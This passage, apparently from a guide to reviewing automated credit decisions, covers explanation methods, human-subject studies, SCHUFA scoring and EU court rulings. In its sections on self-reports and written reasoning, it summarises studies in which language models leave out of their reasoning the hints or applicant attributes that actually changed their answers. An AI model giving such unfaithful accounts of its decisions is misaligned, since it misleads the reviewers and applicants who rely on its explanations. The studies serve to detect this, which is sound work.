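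The direction of the differences is further evidence, since random differences should go up about as often as down. If the second postcode gets the lower score in 24 of the 30 pairs and the higher score in 6, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random differences would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 700 such checks. The reviewer should also look at the size of the differences, because a one-point change could alter the decision only for applicants near the cut-off.

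Even a clear result applies only to the files as a group. To find out whether postcode affected one applicant, the reviewer would have to run that person's own file many times with each postcode.

### How well stated weights match

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) compared stated and measured weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between apartments. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The training data included 5,000 of the characters' choices but never the weights.

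The researchers then measured the models' weights by regression on new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between reported and measured weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the original models, without the training, gave reports that had almost no correlation with them.

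Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

These results are impressive, but they would not justify relying on one stated weight in one person's case. A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the measured ones, and 0.75 means about 56%. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if a model reported every weight at a tenth of its real size.

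Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examined their own workings or learned to report accurately as a side effect of training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses Plunkett's set-up and measures faithfulness by the correlation itself. A reviewer of loan decisions can set aside whether the model introspects, since an accurate report is useful however the model produced it.

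A refusal letter usually names a few main factors. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether language models can name the factor that mattered most in their own choices. The study used four families of models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four factors. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. In 61% of cases, the model named the factor that contributed most in the regression. The rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning, on software choices, to 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning, on policy choices.

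Part of the mismatch comes from near-ties. The model and the regression disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11% of the time where one factor led most clearly.

Freedman and Toni found that the regression was the better guide across 314 cases where its factor differed from the one the model named. Removing the regression's factor changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named factor. The named factors were not arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced one factor with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of a label's border, the models named the irrelevant one in at most 0.3% of cases.

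The models gave more consistent answers across repeated runs when asked, in a separate conversation, to rate how decisive each factor was. These answers didn't match the regression any better, so consistency was again a poor guide to accuracy.

### Stated weights in credit decisions

The results for credit and other financial risks are worse. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues asked four small open models whether each factor would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of a professional licence. They compared the answers with the direction of the SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt, where guessing would give 33%. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, found that language models could identify key risk indicators for loans, but their explanations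 often did not match SHAP either.

The first comparison covers only 12 to 20 factors per task and treats SHAP as the truth. The researchers also asked about each factor in general, without showing the model an applicant, and they suspect the models judged factors by names such as "cash" or "profit". A model might do better when explaining a particular case.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five newer models historical credit applications from Germany. One of the 20 factors was whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, labelled this factor highly important in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett contrast this with their regressions, in which the models on average relied less on protected characteristics than the bank had.

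The contrast is less clear for Claude. On the researchers' scale, its measured weight for foreign-worker status was 0.15, slightly above the bank's 0.13. The models also did badly at the task, agreeing with the recorded credit ratings in 44% to 54% of cases on a sample where random guessing would get 50%.

In a second part of the experiment, Weller and Barkett told the models which factors the bank had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. The models' average weight for the applicant's checking account then rose from 0.18 to 0.35, closer to the bank's. But four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status than before, and the fifth gave it the same weight. Many people would welcome this, since the bank's old practice may have been discriminatory. Even so, a lender that writes its own weights into the instructions can't assume a language model applies them, and has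 to measure the weights the model uses.

### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading hints to questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them, mentioning it as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

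Young applied the idea to 12 open models and examined their reasoning and final answers separately. The hints included a professor's opinion and leaked information. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reviewer who saw only the final answers would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight for a reviewer who also saw the reasoning. The share of cases with the hint only in the reasoning varied widely between models. It was 95% for Step-3.5-Flash and 20% for Qwen3.5-27B.

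These figures are rough. Young counted a mention whenever a keyword such as "source" or "pattern" appeared, but those words can occur for other reasons. He also counted every hinted wrong answer as a result of the hint, although a model might have given some of those answers anyway.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the postcode check. They gave seven models up to 2,500 artificial loan applications in pairs that differed in one attribute. If the decision changed significantly more often in one direction than the other, they checked whether the reasoning gave the attribute as a justification. They classed the attribute as a hidden influence if the reasoning did so in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

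Five of the seven models approved women about 2 or 3 percentage points more often than men, without giving gender as a reason. Two approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of responses, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and a minor one in the approval.

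The researchers also tested their method by instructing a model to favour certain attributes. The method found 85% of the preferences the model was instructed to hide, and never flagged one that appeared openly in the model's output. But the effects in the loan experiment are averages, and most applicants would have got the same decision either way. The model also processed each version of an application only once, so any single changed decision could be due to chance.

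Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In loan decisions, though, Grok often mentioned such attributes only to dismiss them as irrelevant, which Arcuschin and colleagues still count as a mention. The invented lender's model, which states that postcode had no weight, would therefore pass their check. A reviewer has to compare the reasoning's description of a factor's role with the factor's measured effect.

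All these rates depend heavily on the model, and lenders may now use newer models. The reviewer should test the version that scored the case.

### What has to accompany an explanation

Günther and colleagues want whoever provides an explanation to do much of this testing and report the results on an "explanation card". For SHAP values, the card includes the range of changes in the prediction among similar people. For a counterfactual explanation, the card has to cover the assumptions people make when they act on it.

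In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 would not hurt. She might also assume the same advice applies to similar applicants. With a complex model, any of these assumptions could be false, and she has no way of knowing.

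The researchers wrote a card for a simple model trained on old German credit data. The applicant on the card has no savings, and the table shows the card's contents.

| What the applicant needs to know | Answer on the card |
|---|---|
| What would change the decision? | Opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks |
| Would saving more also work? | Yes |
| What has to stay the same? | The applicant must not open a checking account |
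| What makes no difference? | Housing and other loans |
| What could undo the advice? | Changes in other factors, such as job or number of dependants |
| Who else does it apply to? | People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved |

The card also shows the range of balances for which the advice works. If that range were only $14,000 to $14,010, the advice would be correct but practically useless, and the applicant would learn this before she started saving.

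Günther and colleagues have written cards only for counterfactuals and SHAP, and have not yet tested whether people understand the cards better than ordinary explanations. A card for a language model's stated weights would need other information, such as the measured weights and how often the score changes when the file stays the same.

The provider also writes the card, so a reviewer has the same reasons to check it as to check the explanation. Its specific statements make this easier. A reviewer with access to the German model could rescore the applicant with 150 Deutschmarks in savings, then with a different kind of housing, and then with a checking account. If the card is right, the first two changes should lead to approval. The card's conditions don't cover the third, so either result would be compatible with it.

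## What explanations do to reviewers' judgements

A correct explanation of a score improves a review only if it helps the reviewer make a better decision. Researchers can test this by giving people cases with known outcomes, showing explanations for some of the cases, and comparing how often people are right with and without explanations.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested Shapley values in this way, with 37 people completing 3,735 case reviews. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. Four of their five data sets are public and concern credit, income and health in pregnancy. The fifth contains real card payments, which participants reviewed in a copy of a fraud review system where their decisions affected no customers.

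For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the underlying data. Except in the control cases, they also saw a chart of the four largest contributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, though the paper's abstract mentions professionals. Many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The professionals were about 12% faster on a typical case, but not measurably more accurate.

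### Eight versions of one explanation

The charts came from eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing factor. The table shows the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means a better result than with no explanation. For clarity, it means people found the version clearer than the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing factor | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
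|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Another person's values (independent variation) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each factor | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar people (observed pattern) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
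| Values from people with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. For the version with the best accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people get 75% of cases right without an explanation, they could get between 71% and 84% right with this one.

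Explanations didn't save time either. On a typical case, people took between 0% and 16% longer than they did without one.

With the observed pattern, the odds that someone reported higher confidence were 58% higher than without an explanation. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is a little too strong, since one version had an odds ratio of 1.02. But all eight ratios are above 1, and three are around 1.5.

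The extra confidence had little to do with whether the chart was right. To produce charts quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the Shapley values. For six of the versions, the network put the same factor first as a slower, more exact calculation did in 80% to 90% of cases. The two versions that raised confidence the most matched less often, in 63% of cases for the observed pattern and 53% for values that would change the prediction.

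Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, or relying on a machine's output when one should question it. Their results make this plausible, but the researchers don't report whether explanations made people more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Someone can also become more confident in a decision they would have made anyway.

The researchers also checked whether standard measures of explanation quality predicted how people would react. One measure removes the highest-ranked factors first and records how quickly the model becomes unsure. The version that uses zero did best on this measure, but participants found it the least clear. Another measure, sparsity, is higher for explanations that concentrate on a few factors. The version based on a chosen range of scores came first on sparsity and on two other measures, but participants found it confusing too.

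Across individual cases, no standard measure was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparse explanations were associated with lower confidence. This is a good reason not to use these measures to predict what people will find clear. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because a drop in confidence can be an improvement if the person was overconfident. Also, no version changed accuracy measurably, so there was hardly any benefit for the measures to predict.

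A lender that has shown its explanations to be faithful still has to test them on the people who will use them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the standard measures for finding faults in the software.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

Reviewers can do the most good when the model is wrong. In the Feedzai study, people's accuracy fell steeply as the model's score got further from the truth. They may have been misled by the model's inaccurate scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both people and models. To find out which, researchers would need an experiment in which they know where the model fails and vary only what people see.

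In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people recruited online to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments. Most of them had help from a model, which was a weighted sum of either two or eight factors, like a scorecard. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. All of them saw the same facts about each apartment and, in nearly every case, the same predicted price.

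The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments. But the last apartment in the experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, they corrected the model's price less than people who didn't see the weights, even though the bathroom weight that caused the error was on their screens.

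The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, and got similar results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

The next two experiments suggest why. In one, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants got a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Without the note, people had probably been too focused on the weights to notice the layout.

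A later experiment with clinicians gives little reason to expect professional reviewers to do better than these participants, who were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from descriptions whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six of the nine patients, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians saw an explanation as well, in the form of a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on.

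The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The researchers thought this would be obvious to a clinician.

The table shows how far accuracy moved from 73%, the clinicians' result without a model, using figures from The Hospitalist, a trade publication.

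| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Results were slightly better with heatmaps in both rows, but the heatmaps removed only about two points of the eleven-point loss. Clinicians who could see that a model's pneumonia diagnoses were based on bones still accepted many of them. The study was an online survey, and clinicians with a real patient might take more care, though they might also have less time.

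By contrast, Allegheny County's call screeners seem to have resisted wrong scores caused by a software fault, even though they had to guess what drove a family's score. They had the report of suspected abuse, so they could judge a family without relying on the score. This wasn't an experiment on explanations, but it agrees with the apartment results. An agency that wants its staff to catch errors could ask them for a judgement before showing them the score, and could flag cases that are unlike most of the model's training data. Either measure has better evidence behind it than adding a list of contributions.

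### What an ideal reviewer would gain

Experiments like these show that an explanation failed to help, but they can't show whether it ever could have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to find out by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation and without it. This person knows how often every combination of facts goes with every outcome, and always makes the best decision on that basis. In symbols, the ideal person's result is

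R(V) = average over v of [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

where V is the information available and v is what it shows in one case. The decision is a, the truth is s, and u(a, s) measures how good the decision is, given the truth. For each case, the ideal person picks the decision with the best expected result, and R(V) is the average over all cases.

Suppose a lender's model gives the same high risk score to 100 applicants because they all have many credit enquiries. The model uses only the number of enquiries, but each applicant's file also shows where the enquiries came from.

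| Source of the enquiries | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Price-comparison sites | 40 | 8 | 32 |

A decision is right if the reviewer refuses someone who would default or accepts someone who would repay. With only the score, the best policy is to refuse all 100, which is right 56 times. With the files, the ideal reviewer refuses the first group and accepts the second, and is right 48 + 32 = 80 times.

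Now the lender adds an explanation, "too many recent enquiries". It is the same for all 100 applicants, so it can't help the ideal reviewer tell them apart, and the result is still 80. A longer explanation, with Shapley values for every factor, wouldn't change this. The software calculates them from the file and the score, so two applicants with the same file and score get the same values, apart from random sampling error. Guo and colleagues prove the general rule:

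R(file, score, explanation) = R(file, score)

By the same reasoning, the score adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who has all the model's inputs, since the model calculates the score from those inputs. The proof therefore applies to scores as well as explanations. It shows that anyone who offers reviewers an explanation of this kind assumes that reviewers don't already make perfect use of the file.

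That assumption is usually safe. A busy reviewer might refuse everyone with this score and be right 56 times. If the explanation prompts her to look at the enquiries, she may notice that many came from comparison sites, and she could then be right 80 times. But a colleague who has always checked where enquiries came from might read "too many recent enquiries" and stop checking. He would then be right 56 times instead of 80. Only an experiment with real reviewers can show which reaction is more common.

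Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker whom an explanation can help. One has trouble extracting the relevant information from the facts, and may find a short list of factors easier to use than a long file. The other understands the facts but doesn't always choose the best action, and can use the explanation to judge whether the model is right in this case. Someone who knows nothing about how the factors relate to the outcome can't make that judgement, so for them an explanation has to contain direct information about the outcome, such as how often the model is right.

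The proof also holds only if the reviewer has all the information that went into the explanation. An appeals officer who can't see the applicant's file learns something new from "too many recent enquiries", and so does the applicant. In these cases, even an ideal decision-maker could benefit from the explanation.

To use the test, an organisation needs past cases with known right answers, and a lender has these only for the people it accepted. The lender could still measure how well reviewers do on those cases without explanations, and compare this with the best result the files allow. If reviewers are already close to that best result, no explanation calculated from the files can improve their judgements much.

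### Where explanations have helped

Guo and colleagues applied their test to two older experiments with different results. In Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative.

Explanations clearly helped people spot the fake reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. People had a lot of room to improve, because without help they achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that an ideal reader could have achieved.

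But highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for highlighting the right ones, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit therefore may not have come from the information the explanation gave about the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. If the experiment had compared the real highlights only with plain text, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanation.

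With the product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added little to the information they were already using. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. That seems likely, but they did the calculation years after the results came out, so the method still needs to be tested on a future experiment.

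Medical studies show a similar range. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from 2026, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they saw both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8 points with the explanation could be due to chance.

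*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) did find that explanations improved accuracy, but it used only cases in which the model's advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. If the advice is never wrong, anything that makes people follow it will make them more accurate, even a bad explanation in a confident tone. Jabbour's standard model is a fairer test because it could make mistakes, and its heatmaps added only 1.5 points to accuracy.

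Successes like these are not typical. A 2024 meta-analysis of decisions people made with AI, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. About half of the studies it covered had provided an explanation.

Explanations are therefore most likely to help a reviewer when people do the task badly alone, the model is usually right, and the explanation directs them to something they would otherwise miss. People may well be bad at reviewing refused loans alone. But the model is likely to be wrong more often than usual in the cases that are appealed, and an explanation that helps by making people follow the model would do harm there.

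### Trust and the decision to appeal

Explanations also affect the people who receive a decision, and so affect which cases reach a reviewer. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

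Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and raised their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation.

People who got an explanation felt that the court had treated them with more respect, and the researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and increased trust to this feeling. Respect matters in itself, and people who lose in court deserve an explanation whether or not it changes what they do. But a court can explain a wrong ruling just as respectfully as a right one, so the increase in trust is not evidence that the ruling was right.

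People's trust is a poor guide to the quality of a decision in other ways too. In an online experiment, Pfeuffer and co-authors asked 929 people to judge AI systems that allocated resources, and varied the outcome and how transparent the system was. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted trust and perceived fairness better than any other single factor.

The court study measured what people said they would do about an imaginary ruling. Someone who has actually lost a home or custody of a child might react differently, and might have a lawyer's advice. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evaluations, found no study of how AI affected people when a court or other justice service used it to handle their cases.

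If the result holds for real cases, it could be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. An appeal takes time and money, and someone with no chance of winning is better off knowing that early. Hopeless appeals also delay everyone else's. But if people with good cases give up, the errors in their cases go uncorrected.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and that every appeal reaches the right result. The table compares two explanations that each reduce appeals from 500 to 300.

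| | No explanation | Reassures everyone equally | Helps people recognise errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 50 | 30 | 75 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 450 | 270 | 225 |
| Total appeals | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 50 | 70 | 25 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 10% | 10% | 25% |

The number of appeals is the same for both explanations, but one leaves 70 people wrongly refused and the other 25. An agency that only counted appeals would rate them equally. The share of appeals that succeed is a better sign. If it rises as the number of appeals falls, the people who have stopped appealing are mostly those who would have lost.

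An explanation can help people recognise errors only if it contains something that differs between a right decision and a wrong one. Mara, whose lender may have recorded another customer's missed payment on her file, would spot the error if her explanation mentioned the missed payment. A general account of how the lender's model works would be the same for every applicant. It might show a fault that affects all of them, such as a factor the lender shouldn't use, but it couldn't show that her own file was wrong. In the court study, general explanations lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as specific ones.

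Even the success rate of appeals does not directly measure errors among people who never appeal. To estimate how many errors remain among them, the agency would have to review a random sample of uncontested refusals as carefully as it reviews appeals.

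## Finding out what decided the case and what must be disclosed

An applicant can know exactly how her score was calculated and still not know why a lender refused her. The lender may have used an older version of the score, a different score, or a rule unrelated to scores. A reviewer therefore needs a record of the decision itself, and usually only the organisation that made the decision has one.

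Suppose that Jonas, who has 732 SCHUFA points, applies to a bank for a car loan and the bank refuses him. The reviewer should ask the bank for these facts:

| What to ask for | Why it could matter for Jonas |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the score | The bank may still use one of SCHUFA's older scores, which have a different scale. |
| Date of the score | Jonas is ten days short of a higher category for time at his address, so a slightly later score could be better. |
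| Cut-off on that date | A score of 732 passes a cut-off of 700 and fails one of 750. |
| Other scores | The bank may combine SCHUFA's score with one of its own. |
| Fixed rules | A minimum income could have ruled him out whatever his score. |
| Anyone who could override the result | An employee may have looked at the file and written down a different reason. |

With this record, the reviewer can raise the score to the cut-off on paper, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and check whether the bank's rules would then have accepted Jonas. If so, the score decided the case. If not, the score may still have been enough on its own for a refusal. Someone who fails both the cut-off and the income rule would still be refused after fixing only one, so the bank could correctly say of either failure that it made no difference. The reviewer should report both failures.

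This test doesn't work when an employee made the decision, because nobody can rerun the employee's judgement. The next best evidence is how the bank treated other people. Suppose it refused 640 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below its cut-off. Of those 1,000, 600 also failed the income rule, and the bank would have refused them whatever their score. It refused just 40 of the 400 whose only problem was the score, so the overall refusal rate makes the score look more important than it was. If the bank had refused 392 of those 400, the employees' review would have been close to a formality.

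### From published points to a bail decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use before trial, has published points, so a reviewer can follow a case from the facts to the decision. Daniel is an invented 30-year-old who is charged with theft. He already had another charge pending, he has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour, and he missed a court date last year. The PSA scores him on two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. (He has too few points for its third result, a warning flag for violence.)

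| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | Not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | 4 | 4 |

The last row comes from a published conversion table. For missing court, a total of 3 or 4 becomes a score of 4. For a new arrest, a total of 3 or 4 becomes a score of 3, and a total of 5 or 6 becomes a score of 4.

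If the earlier conviction belongs to someone else, Daniel should have one point fewer on each scale. His score for a new arrest would fall from 4 to 3, but his score for missing court would stay at 4, because a total of 3 points also converts to a score of 4.

Whether the error matters depends on the local Release Conditions Matrix. In one county, the suggested condition might be monthly phone calls for both Daniel's wrong scores and his correct ones, so the error would not change the suggestion. In another, it might be phone calls for the correct scores but weekly office visits for the wrong ones, so the error could require Daniel to visit an office every week.

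The points are the same everywhere, but the table varies, and the judge in either county can depart from it. To explain Daniel's conditions, a reviewer therefore needs the points, the table in force on the day, and the judge's reasons.

### SCHUFA's other scores

In September 2026, reporters at the German broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that companies can get more from SCHUFA than the score whose points are published. According to the summary of their findings in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, and they request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria.

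According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a trade press commentary, the mortgage score uses different factors and weights, and SCHUFA plans more scores for special purposes. The extra data can include the number of loans a person has and the size of their loan and lease commitments.

SCHUFA denied that it had broken its transparency promise, saying it had never announced that it would offer only one score and that the new score only replaces six older industry scores by the end of 2028. This may well be true, but SCHUFA also advertises that consumers now see the same score as companies, and most readers would assume this means their bank sees what they see. The consumer federation vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that consumers can't follow the additional assessments in the same way.

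A separate mortgage score makes sense because, as IT Finanzmagazin points out, a bank shouldn't assess a property loan of 500,000 euros the same way as a consumer loan of 5,000. But this only justifies using different factors, and SCHUFA could publish points for those too. Three hundred requests a week is only about 15,600 a year, but many of these applicants will be applying for the largest loan of their lives.

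Far more people are affected by the slow switch from the older scores. When a quarter of the companies that had bought industry scores were using the new one, only eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest score customers were. SCHUFA expected this to rise to 25 by the end of 2026. If the largest customers make most of the requests, the new score's share of all decisions is probably smaller than its share of companies. A bank generally has to notify its supervisor and get approval before it can switch, so the delay isn't necessarily due to reluctance.

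Under the old system, one person had several scores at once. Blasek (2025), in slides for an IT law conference, gives an example of someone with a base score of 99.62%, which SCHUFA disclosed for free. The person's industry scores, which came with a paid report, were 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks, 9986 for shops and 9988 for mail order.

Suppose Jonas now applies for a property loan. His 732 points are rated "good", but the bank refuses him because of his mortgage score. SCHUFA's explanation of the 732 points would be fully correct but would not explain the refusal. It could even harm him if he saw that he lost 88 points for his recent move and waited a few years to reapply, when the real problem was something else.

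If the bank instead gets the size of Jonas's lease payments from SCHUFA and enters it in its own model, the bank's calculation decides the case. SCHUFA then couldn't tell him why he didn't get the loan, even if it explained every score it had produced for him.

### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, the right to an explanation depends on who made the decision and how. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

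In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected the argument that these rules don't apply to credit bureaus because they only supply a number and their customers decide what to do with it. Credit bureaus had been able to argue this for years. In that case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it gave her the score and an outline of how scoring works, but didn't tell her which information it had used or with what weight.

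The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This closes the gap, but oddly, whether SCHUFA has made a "decision" about Jonas now depends on what another company does with the score afterwards. SCHUFA could send the same score to two banks, one that refuses 10% of the people whose only problem is the score and another that refuses 98%. Jonas would have a weak claim to an explanation in the first case and a strong one in the second. In C-634/21, the German court that had asked for the ruling found that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice set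 no percentage, so it is unclear whether a score would count as a decision if the bank refused 60%.

Article 22 also gives a person grounds to object whether or not the score was right. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it and protects the person's interests. If none of these applies, the decision is unlawful even if the applicant would have defaulted. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human review, give their own point of view and contest the decision. Jonas could use these rights to get a new decision, though it might not be any better.

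Some rights apply whether or not the decision was automated. As vzbv explains, Article 15 also lets people find out what data a company holds about them, where it came from and how the company uses it, and to get a free copy. Jonas can therefore ask the bank for the score it received even if an employee made the decision.

### How much an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-203/22 on how to interpret "meaningful information about the logic involved". The case began in Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

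The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

By this standard, the coefficients of a logistic regression would be a poor explanation for Jonas, even though an expert could use them to recalculate his score, and "We use logistic regression" would be worse. It would be better to tell him that he has 732 points and would have had 767 without the bank enquiry in the past year. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude reasons taken from a simpler proxy model, unless the proxy matches the model that scored the person.

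The ruling still leaves the company a good deal of choice. Usually, many changes would have led to a different result, and the court did not specify which of them the company has to mention or whom it should compare the person with.

The court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method secret, and that national law can't automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person gets to see, so a secret can limit what Jonas learns.

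### The German judgments of October 2026

SCHUFA had long been able to keep its weights secret in Germany. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that people could not demand its score formula, including the weights of the individual elements. According to Blasek, people who asked for an explanation therefore learned the method, such as logistic regression, but not which information had counted or how much.

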